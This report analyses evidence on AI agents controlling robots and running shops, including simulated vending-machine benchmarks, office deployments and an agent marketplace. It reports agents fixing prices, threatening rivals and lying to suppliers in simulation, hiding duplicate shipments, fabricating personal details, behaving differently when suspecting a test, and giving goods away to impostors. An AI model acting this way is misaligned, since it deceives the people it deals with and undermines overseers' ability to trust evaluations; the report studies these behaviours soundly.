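In the nearest equivalent, Berman and colleagues had models steer a simulated robot dog through eleven navigation tasks. Ready-made software handled the walking, as it handled the driving in Butter-Bench. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 54 points out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40. Telling the model which way the robot was facing, in degrees, raised the score in every configuration. This suggests that models still have trouble keeping track of their position, the same problem that left Claude Opus 4.1 lost in front of the packages.

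Results on a real robot dog were similar. No model could complete one loop of an office corridor using vision alone, whatever help the researchers gave it. Some models steered the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others treated the turn as already made, tried to turn again and went the wrong way.

Berman and colleagues also found that adding a language model can make a robot perform worse. They had language models supervise a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated robot arm. The supervisors could accept, change or replace each movement. On familiar tasks, every supervisor did worse than the arm's model alone, often because it overrode good movements. The strongest supervisors helped only on new tasks, which the arm's model could not complete by itself.

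Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tests whether a model can write software that makes a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and compared 15 models with a baseline that its team had built using coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the baseline on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average matched the baseline on only three. It had the most trouble reconstructing the office in 3D from video. On the real drone, it followed the person more closely than the baseline did, but it could not get from room to room and flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

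Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models' average performance on these tasks is about six months behind their best runs. An operator who has seen one successful demonstration should therefore ask how many attempts it took.

Tasks that need hands, which Butter-Bench deliberately left out, remain difficult. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of real robot arms for 16 household tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts at tasks that mainly required a good grip and accurate placement, such as stacking cups. When the task also required the right amount of force, as in opening and closing a drawer, it succeeded in 10 of 21. It failed all 12 attempts at tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap, where the gripper has to let go and take hold again without losing progress. Results were almost the same in a matched simulation, so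 operators may be able to find many of these failures before risking hardware.

### Project Fetch with human teams

In Butter-Bench the model chose each action as the robot moved, whereas in Project Fetch it helped write programs that then controlled the robot.

In the first phase, Anthropic randomly split its eight volunteers into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. Both teams first used the manufacturer's controller to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot dog, get data from its camera and lidar, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

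The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, because there were several methods online and some of the advice was incorrect. The team without Claude believed some of that advice and rejected the easiest method. It still had not connected by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

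The unaided team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot, though it had to steer from occasional still images while the assisted team had live video. It was also faster at tracking the robot's position. The assisted team had nearly solved that problem in about the same time, but its plot had the coordinates flipped. The team tried a different approach, which failed, and then came back to fix the original error.

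The hint made the unaided team look faster than it was. But its members were working without Claude, which they normally used every day, so people used to working without AI might have done better. With only one team on each side, the difference could also be partly due to who was on each team.

### Project Fetch with Claude alone

Before the first phase, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. The model got stuck connecting to the robot. In the second phase, Ilie and colleagues ran three trials of Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The table compares its average times with those of the two teams.

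| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | About 9.6 minutes |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Did not finish | 264 minutes | About 12.1 minutes |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Programmed the robot to fetch the ball | No | No | No |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was almost 19 times as fast as the assisted team and almost 38 times as fast as the unaided one. The gap is too large for chance to explain, but its cause is less clear, because the second phase both used a newer model at its highest effort setting and removed the people, who have to read, type and agree on a plan. Testing a team that uses Opus 4.7 would show how much of the gain came from the better model. Without that test, we can't tell whether people now slow the model down or would help it finish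 the job.

The researcher who set up the laptop and approved each step also did some work that the teams had to do themselves. Opus 4.7 skipped the tasks that required a person to hold a controller.

The code totals are easy to misread, because a low line count may mean that a programmer found the right method quickly or barely got started. Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the assisted team, but the unaided team wrote nearly as little and completed fewer tasks. The assisted team's total was high because four people, each with their own copy of Claude, tried several approaches at once. They also worked on side projects, such as a controller that accepted spoken-style commands like "do push-ups".

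The comparison between the two models working alone may be the most informative. Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Opus 4.7 connected to it and completed every task that either team had managed in this part of the experiment. Anthropic had made no special effort in between to improve its models at robotics.

The first phase measured what Ilie and colleagues call *uplift*, the difference that access to AI makes to people's performance. The second phase provides evidence about autonomy in programming a robot, but much weaker evidence about autonomy in operating one. Ilie and colleagues don't report how often the researcher refused to approve a command, which an operator would need to know before removing the approval step.

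### Why the robot could not fetch the ball

Opus 4.7's program could find the ball, move the robot behind it and knock it towards the starting point, but the robot hit the ball with too little control to bring it back. The assisted team had got about as far in the first phase.

People who steered the robot by hand could do it with some practice. They watched where the ball went after each nudge, worked out what had gone wrong, and made the next nudge softer or changed its angle. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the result of each action affects the next one. The task takes more than one nudge in the right direction because a light ball that starts slightly off course will keep drifting.

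The language model's slow responses are probably not the main explanation, because the program Opus 4.7 wrote could react without waiting for the model. The program needed a good rule for correcting the robot's movements, and finding one takes repeated trials with a real ball. The hardware was capable of the task, since an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience programmed it successfully. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and a better scaffold.

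### Keeping people and property safe

The most alarming moment in Project Fetch came from a human error. The assisted team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone.

An approval step might not have caught this mistake. "One metre per second for five seconds" looks harmless to an approver who doesn't know where the table is. Software could multiply the speed by the time and reject the command if the result exceeds the clear distance that the lidar measures. This check would catch arithmetic mistakes made by either a model or a person.

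Berman and colleagues describe two similar incidents with models in control. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can and assessed it as safely to one side. The robot dog walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers intervened. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot towards the glass until someone stopped it.

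These models often took 5 to 15 seconds to respond when processing images. A robot that keeps moving at half a metre per second covers 2.5 to 7.5 metres in that time, so the model can't be relied on for emergency stops. The operator needs short commands that expire by themselves, a low speed limit, sensors that stop the motors directly, and a person close enough to reach the power switch.

Software can also check the model's proposals before the robot moves. *Agent2Act*, the system that connects the models to simulated robots in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), validates each proposed action before converting it into robot commands. The benchmark also determines whether the robot succeeded independently of the model's own assessment. This is sensible for real robots too, because some of the older models that Berman and colleagues tested reported getting closer to a table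 while the robot was walking away from it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs expect growing pressure to treat human oversight as a cost once models match a human baseline, and operators will be tempted to remove the people who supervise increasingly reliable robots. Misuse is also a concern, because a drone like theirs becomes more useful to both rescue teams and stalkers if it can follow a chosen person through a building without hitting a wall.

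### Agibot's 24-hour shop

In November 2026 the Chinese company Agibot had six humanoid robots work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and streamed it live. *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the company counted 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 in which a robot greeted or served a customer and 147 in which one made coffee. Two robots failed their assessment after struggling with cleaning and stock, according to *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

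Agibot's 24-hour test of six robots in a convenience store had real customers and published failures, but it is not yet useful evidence about language-model autonomy. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese account, describes an "agent" framework called Genie Master and a night shift without a human store manager. Neither detail shows that a language model chose the robots' actions or that nobody was helping them remotely. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) also relays the caution that the livestream doesn't prove the robots could work without interruption or human assistance.

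A count of human takeovers would be better evidence about autonomy than the total number of tasks. If people had to take over on 2% of the 1,730 tasks, they would do so about 35 times, or once every 41 minutes, and the shop would still need someone on duty all night.

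## Working out how much a few deployments prove

One of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed to sell a customer MacBooks for $5 each. One well-documented case like this shows that agents can fail in this way. That is enough to refute a claim that an agent never falls for impostors, and perhaps enough to justify an approval step. But an operator can't learn from one case how often to expect the failure, or whether a particular cause, such as the choice of model, produced it, so the operator still won't know how to fix it.

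To estimate how often a trick works on agents, we need to know how many times they faced it. Suppose customers tried the same trick on all seven of Andon Labs' office machines and it worked on one. The obvious estimate is 14%, but a 90% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 52%. The result is therefore consistent with the trick working on 2% of machines or on half of them.

To establish a cause, we need to know what would have happened without it. The MacBook agent saw only users' names on Slack, so an impostor looked just like a member of staff. That is a persuasive explanation for the price it gave, but it might have given the same price to a customer who impersonated nobody, since an agent also agreed to sell such a customer a Cybertruck for $1. Replaying the MacBook conversation twenty times with the customer's account number visible and twenty times without it would help show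 whether the missing number affected the price.

A list of cases is also weak evidence about causes. Of the eight examples that Andon Labs published in August 2025, five involve Claude Sonnet 4 and three involve OpenAI models. All the giveaways and grandiose language come from Claude, while the invented tool, team and inspection come from the OpenAI models. But Andon Labs had used six models and doesn't say how much work each one did. If Claude ran most of the machines, it would produce most of the giveaways even if it was no more generous than the others. The founders may also have questioned the OpenAI agents more closely.

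### What a clean record rules out

Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had refused to be shut down. Its seven machines had served more than 500 people by then. A clean record like this can't show that the refusal rate is zero, but it rules out high rates.

Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of producing a refusal, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no refusals in *n* trials is then (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, we find the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

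(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above the upper bound, *n* trials with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If each machine counts as one trial, *n* is 7 and the bound is 35%. This is a weak result, because even if a third of all such machines would refuse at some point, there would be about a 6% chance of picking seven that never did. If each user counts as one trial, *n* is 500 and the bound is 0.6%. Both bounds come from the same record, so a company could make its results sound more reassuring by counting users instead of machines.

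Counting users this way is valid only if they are independent, and people who share a machine are not. They deal with the same agent, working from the same notes, and one customer can change how it treats everyone else. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of people by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of people in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 500 users on seven machines, *m* is about 71. Nobody has measured ρ for vending agents, so this example uses 0.1 for illustration. The divisor is then 1 + 70 × 0.1, or 8. The 500 users therefore provide as much evidence as about 62 independent users, and the bound rises to nearly 5%.

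| ρ | Effective number of users | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 294 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 62 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 19% |
| 1 | 7 | 35% |

We can't tell from the clean record which row is right, because ρ describes how results vary between machines, and here every machine had the same result. Even 35% may be too optimistic. The seven machines shared an operator, much of a scaffold and a handful of models, so a weakness in one machine could well be present in the others.

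For shutdown, the natural trial is an attempt to shut an agent down, but Andon Labs doesn't say how many attempts it made. After ten attempts without a refusal, the upper bound on the refusal rate would be 26%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 such attempts. The number of users is more relevant to the company's finding that no agent tried to collect sensitive information from customers, since each customer gave an agent an opportunity to do so.

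The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every event. If the reviewers caught only half the attempts to collect sensitive information, the 4.7% bound would double to about 9%.

### How failures reach the public

Operators choose which cases to publish. Andon Labs saw several attempts a day to trick the agent at most sites. Two a day on seven machines would be 420 attempts a month, from which the company picked eight examples. The agents may have resisted nearly all the other attempts or given in to most of them. With little effort, an operator could publish the conversations it found most interesting and also report how many of 200 drawn at random contained a failure. If none did, the upper bound on the share of conversations with a failure would be about 1.5%, before any correction for clustering.

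Once a deployment is public, its funny failures spread much further than its dull ones. A late reorder of crisps doesn't become a news story, though late reorders may cost a shop more in a year than one absurd purchase.

Repeated coverage can make one observation look like several. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) and other articles from summer 2026 all described the same simulation by Andon Labs. Details can also change as a story is repeated. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's profit in a contest against other models. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, that figure is the model's average final balance, including the starting money, when it ran a machine with no competitors. Opus 5 therefore can't have earned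 it by breaking agreements with rivals.

Human interventions can keep an agent's failures out of the results. Suppose an agent proposes twenty foolish orders and an approver stops nineteen. The accounts show only one bad purchase, so anyone using them to decide whether the approver is still needed would underestimate the agent's errors by a factor of twenty. An operator therefore needs to count the stopped orders as well as the completed ones.

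Switching models divides the evidence among them. A shop that switches every three months gets only three months of evidence about each model. If the six models had served equal shares of the 500 users, each would have had about 83, and the bound for any one model would be 3.5% instead of 0.6%, even before correcting for clustering.

Novelty distorts the early figures too, because people who come to see an AI shopkeeper make stranger requests than people who come to buy a drink. Reporting the first month's incidents separately would at least make this effect visible.

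Selective publication and retelling can make agents look worse than they are, while interventions make them look better. Outsiders rarely know the size of either effect, so they can't predict how far these biases cancel out.

### Vending-Bench

A simulation can provide many more trials than a real shop, all from the same starting point. Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench tested whether a model could manage a simulated vending machine over a long period without losing track of what it was doing. Vending-Bench 2 adds problems the company learned about from its real machines. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or deliver something other than what they promised, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

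Each run covers one simulated year, and the model starts with $500. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. The goods arrive at a storage site, and the model moves them to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, or $730 a year, so a model that sells nothing will go bankrupt. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

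Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI. The table compares that estimate with September 2026 scores from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
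| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

With only five or six runs per model, many of the gaps in the table could be due to luck. Claude Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the leaderboard gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 around the two scores. Another five runs could easily reverse their order. The same caution applies to Andon Labs' remark that Grok had beaten the newest Claude Opus for the first time, since the difference was about $1,300. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,500 over Opus 4.7 is much harder to explain by luck.

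The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. A year's run costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those costs shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### Price-fixing and lies in the simulation

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Сизов describes a run in which Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 together. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it. After Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the "management" and demanded a fine or disqualification.

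Management was just an email address that always sent the same noncommittal reply. Real companies that fix prices risk prosecution and lawsuits from customers. The models faced neither, so the simulation may produce more collusion than a real market would. But Andon Labs told the models that it would judge them "solely" on their final bank balance, and an operator could easily write a similar instruction for a real shop.

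Earlier Claude models had also colluded to fix prices. Futurism reports that bottled water rose to $3 in one game. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.8 joined an agreement, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and threatened a price war against any rival that broke the agreement.

The September models stopped colluding but lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of not telling suppliers about duplicate shipments.

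Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model wrote it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is sensible because it excludes most simple forgetting. It may miss some real lies, but that is better here than counting memory errors as lies.

Misconduct doesn't seem necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but honesty may not be why, since it also left its machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

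Small samples can be informative when the difference is large. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four, though it considered the idea and rejected it about thirty times. If six of the ten games were going to involve collusion whichever Claude model was playing, all six would be Opus 5's games by chance only once in 210 times. The two models therefore probably behaved differently. The cause is less certain because their opponents also changed, and at least one of Opus 5's opponents was proposing cartels.

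The evidence that Claude Fable 5 is more inclined to collude than Opus 4.8 is borderline. Fable 5 initiated every cartel in its first five Arena games, but Andon Labs recognised that five games were too few and ran 24 more simulations. The company reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large in Fable 5's direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

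Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs corrected for this by comparing the share of emails that tried to coordinate prices, and Fable 5's share was still more than double. Few reports on field deployments include this correction, because it requires counting all the messages, including the harmless ones.

### Whether simulated profit has predicted real profit

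No one appears to have published a comparison of the same models running the same kind of machine in the simulation and in an office, so we can't calculate how well simulated profit predicts real profit. The indirect evidence is mixed.

The simulation and the real deployments show the same general trend. Newer models earn more in the simulation, and margins at Anthropic's office shop improved after its loss-making first phase as Claudius moved to newer models, though its tools changed too. The amounts are much harder to reconcile. GPT-5.5 averages $7,524 in the simulation, but the Stockholm café, which had switched to it by June, was still losing money in November. A café has to pay rent and baristas as well as manage its stock, so this is not a fair test of the simulation.

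The simulation seems to understate the cost of running an agent. In it, GPT-6 Astra costs $810 a year, or about $2.22 a day. At the real café, where ten coffees bring in about $32, the model often cost at least as much as the day's revenue. A real agent has to answer staff, customers and officials at all hours, while a simulated one can skip to the next morning.

The simulation also includes much less conversation. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, whereas one Wall Street Journal reporter exchanged over 140 messages with Claudius to get it to make everything free. Simulated customers respond to prices and sometimes demand refunds, but they don't spend hours trying to persuade the agent to adopt a new identity, such as that of a communist. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will hold its prices in an office where people keep bargaining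 with it.

This may explain why the two settings have raised such different concerns. The office agents of 2025 gave too much away, while the simulated agents of 2026 lied and fixed prices to earn more. Newer training could explain some of the change, but Luna reportedly ran on Opus 4.8, one of the models that fixed prices in the simulation, when it excused an employee who was late for most shifts. The same model can apparently be ruthless with a competitor and lenient with a colleague, so testing how it treats one is a poor way to predict how it will treat the other.

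Andon Labs could test the prediction by rotating five models through five similar office machines, a month at a time, and checking whether the order of their profits matches the leaderboard. If the leaderboard had no predictive value, the two orders would match exactly one time in 120. With three models they would match by luck one time in six, so three would be too few.

Until someone does this, the simulation is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. In one run, Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a supplier for a supposed membership. An operator can decide that a person should check new suppliers before the first payment without knowing whether that would happen once a year or once a decade in a real shop. TechRepublic similarly treats the Opus 5 results as a reason for stronger controls, but not as proof of how the model would behave in a live business.

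Field trials are still necessary for finding problems. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to the simulation after its experience with real machines. Latent Space also argues, in the introduction to its interview with the founders, that benchmark scores don't always capture how a model performs in the real world. The two methods work well in sequence. A shop reveals an unexpected failure, and researchers then repeat the situation in simulation enough times to estimate how often the failure occurs and test possible causes.

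### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested than when its customers appear to be real. The simulation includes a strong sign of a test, since Andon Labs says in the instructions that it will evaluate the model's performance after a year.

Claude Fable 5.2 went further and recognised the benchmark. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as a test question. It was partly right, because Andon Labs does program such troubles into the simulation. Fable 5.2 finished only 12th, after placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargaining weakly. Treating events as tests might have made it buy more cautiously,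 but one model's runs can't establish that, and it may be a cautious buyer anyway.

A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than usual. It has a reason to behave better if it thinks the test measures honesty, but it may behave worse if it thinks no real person can lose money, as Fable 5 did when it reasoned that it could skip a payment to simulated customers.

Opus 4.8 sometimes considered how the simulation might punish it. In one case it noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that coordinating prices wasn't against the rules, and went ahead. In another it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on ethical grounds. The refusals look identical in a table of results, but one that depends on the risk of a penalty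 is weaker evidence that the model would also refuse in a shop where nobody is checking.

Anthropic's 2026 findings suggest that the choices of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, were often affected by its belief that it was in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version frequently suspected it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Operators need this information most, because a model that always suspects a test but acts the same regardless is not a problem.

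In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated on a task far less often when a line in its instructions mentioned a test of behaviour. The line hardly affected how often the previous version cheated. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the task did not involve running a business. But if the effect is general, announced tests will overstate how well models behave elsewhere.

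Field deployments avoid part of this problem because the agent's actions have real effects whatever it believes, but the agent may still suspect a test. An agent whose customers keep asking for metal cubes and claiming to be its chief executive has good reason to wonder whether its shop is real. It could then ignore a real complaint because it thinks the complaint is part of the test. An operator can search the agent's reasoning for words such as "simulation" and "test", and compare how it treated customers with and without those suspicions. This comparison takes little work, but it is imperfect because strange requests may cause both the suspicion and the bad decisions.

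### Project Deal

Controlled comparisons are possible outside a simulation. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a one-week market in its San Francisco office where Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how it should bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the volunteers, and nobody could intervene.

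Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The deals were real in only one market, an all-Opus one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

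People in the mixed markets got Opus or Haiku at random, so differences in their results are evidence about the model's effect. Project Vend could not provide such evidence because its changes overlapped. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a considerable difference given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

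Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The instructions themselves made no statistically significant difference. An operator who didn't adjust for asking prices might have attributed the whole $6 to the instructions.

Anthropic also accounted for clustering in the 782 deals across the four markets. One person's deals resemble each other because they reflect the same belongings, tastes and instructions, so the deals are not all independent. An analysis of Andon Labs' 500 users should likewise account for clustering, by machine rather than by person.

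The study has limits as field evidence. The measured advantage of Opus comes from the mixed markets, where the agents agreed to deals that the owners never carried out. The goods, owners and asking prices were real, and participants didn't know until the end which market would count, which makes the study more realistic than a test with invented products. But the volunteers were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, and few of them had any reason to cheat, as some people in a public market would.

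Some odd events in Project Deal show only that a failure is possible. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic doesn't say how often agents made up details like that, and 69 people over one week is too small a sample to measure how often anything rare happens.

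The employees' ratings did not reveal the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. An operator who waits for complaints may therefore never learn that an agent is getting customers worse prices. Giving the same requests to a second model, without sending its replies, would at least show how the opening offers differ, but not how the customer would have answered.

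## Using the evidence to decide how much autonomy to allow

Andon Labs said it plans to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions because its agent offered $5 MacBooks to an impostor. The trial's influence is documented in this case, because the company named both the result and the decision it led to. When a company says only that a trial informed its thinking, the claim is much harder to check, because outsiders can't tell what the company would have done without the trial.

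### How developers use the results

Anthropic writes that following autonomy through work like its Project Vend shop "helps us to anticipate and reason about" AIs that could improve themselves and earn money. It mentions the shop alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under that policy, Anthropic tests whether models can do AI research, but the shop is separate from those tests. Anthropic doesn't name a release, safeguard or threshold that the shop's results changed.

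The results of the first phase changed the shop. After that phase, Anthropic suggested better search tools and customer records, and Claudius had both in the second phase.

A forecast drawn from a trial can depend very little on the result, as Anthropic's broader conclusion shows. Anthropic wrote that failure would suggest "vibe management" was not yet about to become the new "vibe coding". The shop then lost money, and Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because it thought better tools and models would fix many of the mistakes. Both statements can be true, but a reader could have predicted the second whether the shop made a profit or a loss, so the trial can't have had much effect on it.

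The most prominent use of Andon Labs' work by a developer seems to involve the simulation, Vending-Bench. Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Latent Space reports that Andon Labs' evaluation was the only outside one to get its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the section described increasingly aggressive behaviour. Latent Space presents this as an example of what Vending-Bench can reveal, but doesn't connect it to any decision about how Anthropic released the model.

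Andon Labs's tests may have affected a release without leaving a public trace. Backlund told Latent Space that Anthropic was an early customer for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, none of which Andon Labs published. But those evaluations came before the vending machine, so they wouldn't be evidence that field trials affect releases.

Petersson concedes that a shop and a café are too few to establish which models make a profit in the real world, but thinks they are valuable for the behaviour they reveal. He also finds worrying behaviour less interesting if newer models show less of it. That is a sensible way for a researcher to choose what to study, but an operator has to work with the current model. If a café keeps running out of bread because its model fails to order it, the café loses customers even if next year's model will fix the problem.

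An operator can make a trial more useful by writing down beforehand how the results will affect the agent's autonomy. For example, the operator might set a rule that if the agent sells more than 2% of items below cost in its second month, a person will approve its prices in the third. For a shop that sells 300 items a month, the limit would be six items. The operator can still ignore the rule, but would have to explain why.

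### What the OECD's monitor recorded

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI. It labels a case an incident if harm has occurred and a hazard if harm could occur. Its entry on Andon Market, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), has the label "AI incident". Software generated the text, and a notice tells readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members, so it would be a mistake to cite the entry as a finding against the shop.

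The entry lists three articles, all dated 11 April 2026. Two have the same headline, and the third appears to be the same NBC News story under another title, so the evidence probably comes from one piece of reporting. The entry's descriptions of harm are also vague. One explanation lists Luna's false claims about the lease and product orders as harm to the store's management and outsiders, without identifying what anyone lost.

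The OECD's entry on the Stockholm café, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), contradicts itself. According to its summary, no direct harm had yet occurred. In the explanation underneath, the OECD classes the case as an incident on the grounds that Mona had directly violated labour rights and harmed an employee's well-being, citing the right to disconnect, the handling of leave and demands for money. A researcher counting harmful incidents could therefore include or exclude the café, depending on which paragraph they relied on.

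The monitor is still useful for finding news reports. But an operator who wants to know how often AI managers harm workers would have to do most of the work themselves, by reading those reports, removing duplicates and deciding what counts as harm.

### What the Swedish inspection examined

Petersson told Fortune that the café had attracted the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities and passed an inspection. Lichtenberg reported this on 2 June 2026, so the inspection took place within about six weeks of the café's opening. The article refers twice to "inspections" but describes only one. It doesn't date the inspection, name the agency or list what the inspectors checked, and its only source for the result is Petersson, a co-founder of the company they inspected.

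The agency was presumably the Swedish Work Environment Authority. According to its general guidance, *What happens during an inspection?*, inspectors most often look at the documents an employer must keep about managing the work environment, and then tour the workplace. They usually announce the visit and explain how to prepare for it. A safety representative or another employee representative normally takes part.

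If the café's inspection followed this pattern, a pass is reasonable evidence that the inspector found the paperwork and premises acceptable, but weak evidence about Mona. An inspector touring the café would see human baristas making and serving coffee, as Brooks describes, while the AI's management would be visible mainly in messages and rotas. Either Mona or someone at Andon Labs could have written the paperwork, and it would show much about the agent's ability only if Mona wrote it.

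An employee representative might have told the inspector about Mona's messages at night and forgotten holidays, but we don't know whether one did. Lichtenberg presents the inspection as one of the achievements of businesses without human decision-makers. However, the authority inspects employers, and an AI agent can't be an employer, so a person at Andon Labs would have had to answer for the café whatever Mona had done.

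Swedish law generally lets anyone request official documents, so an outsider could ask the authority for its record of the visit. The record should show whether the inspector knew that an AI set the rota, who wrote the safety documents and whether the authority asked for any changes. Until someone publishes the record, the inspection shouldn't count as a reason to give Mona more control over staff.

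### The rules for agents that hire and dismiss people

Ordinary licensing has affected these businesses more visibly than AI law has. Petersson told Latent Space that permits to open a café would take about four months in San Francisco and two weeks in Stockholm. Laws on AI managers will soon matter more, particularly in Europe.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment and worker management as high-risk, including those intended to screen applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor performance. Mona recruited the café's staff, so it would very probably qualify. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

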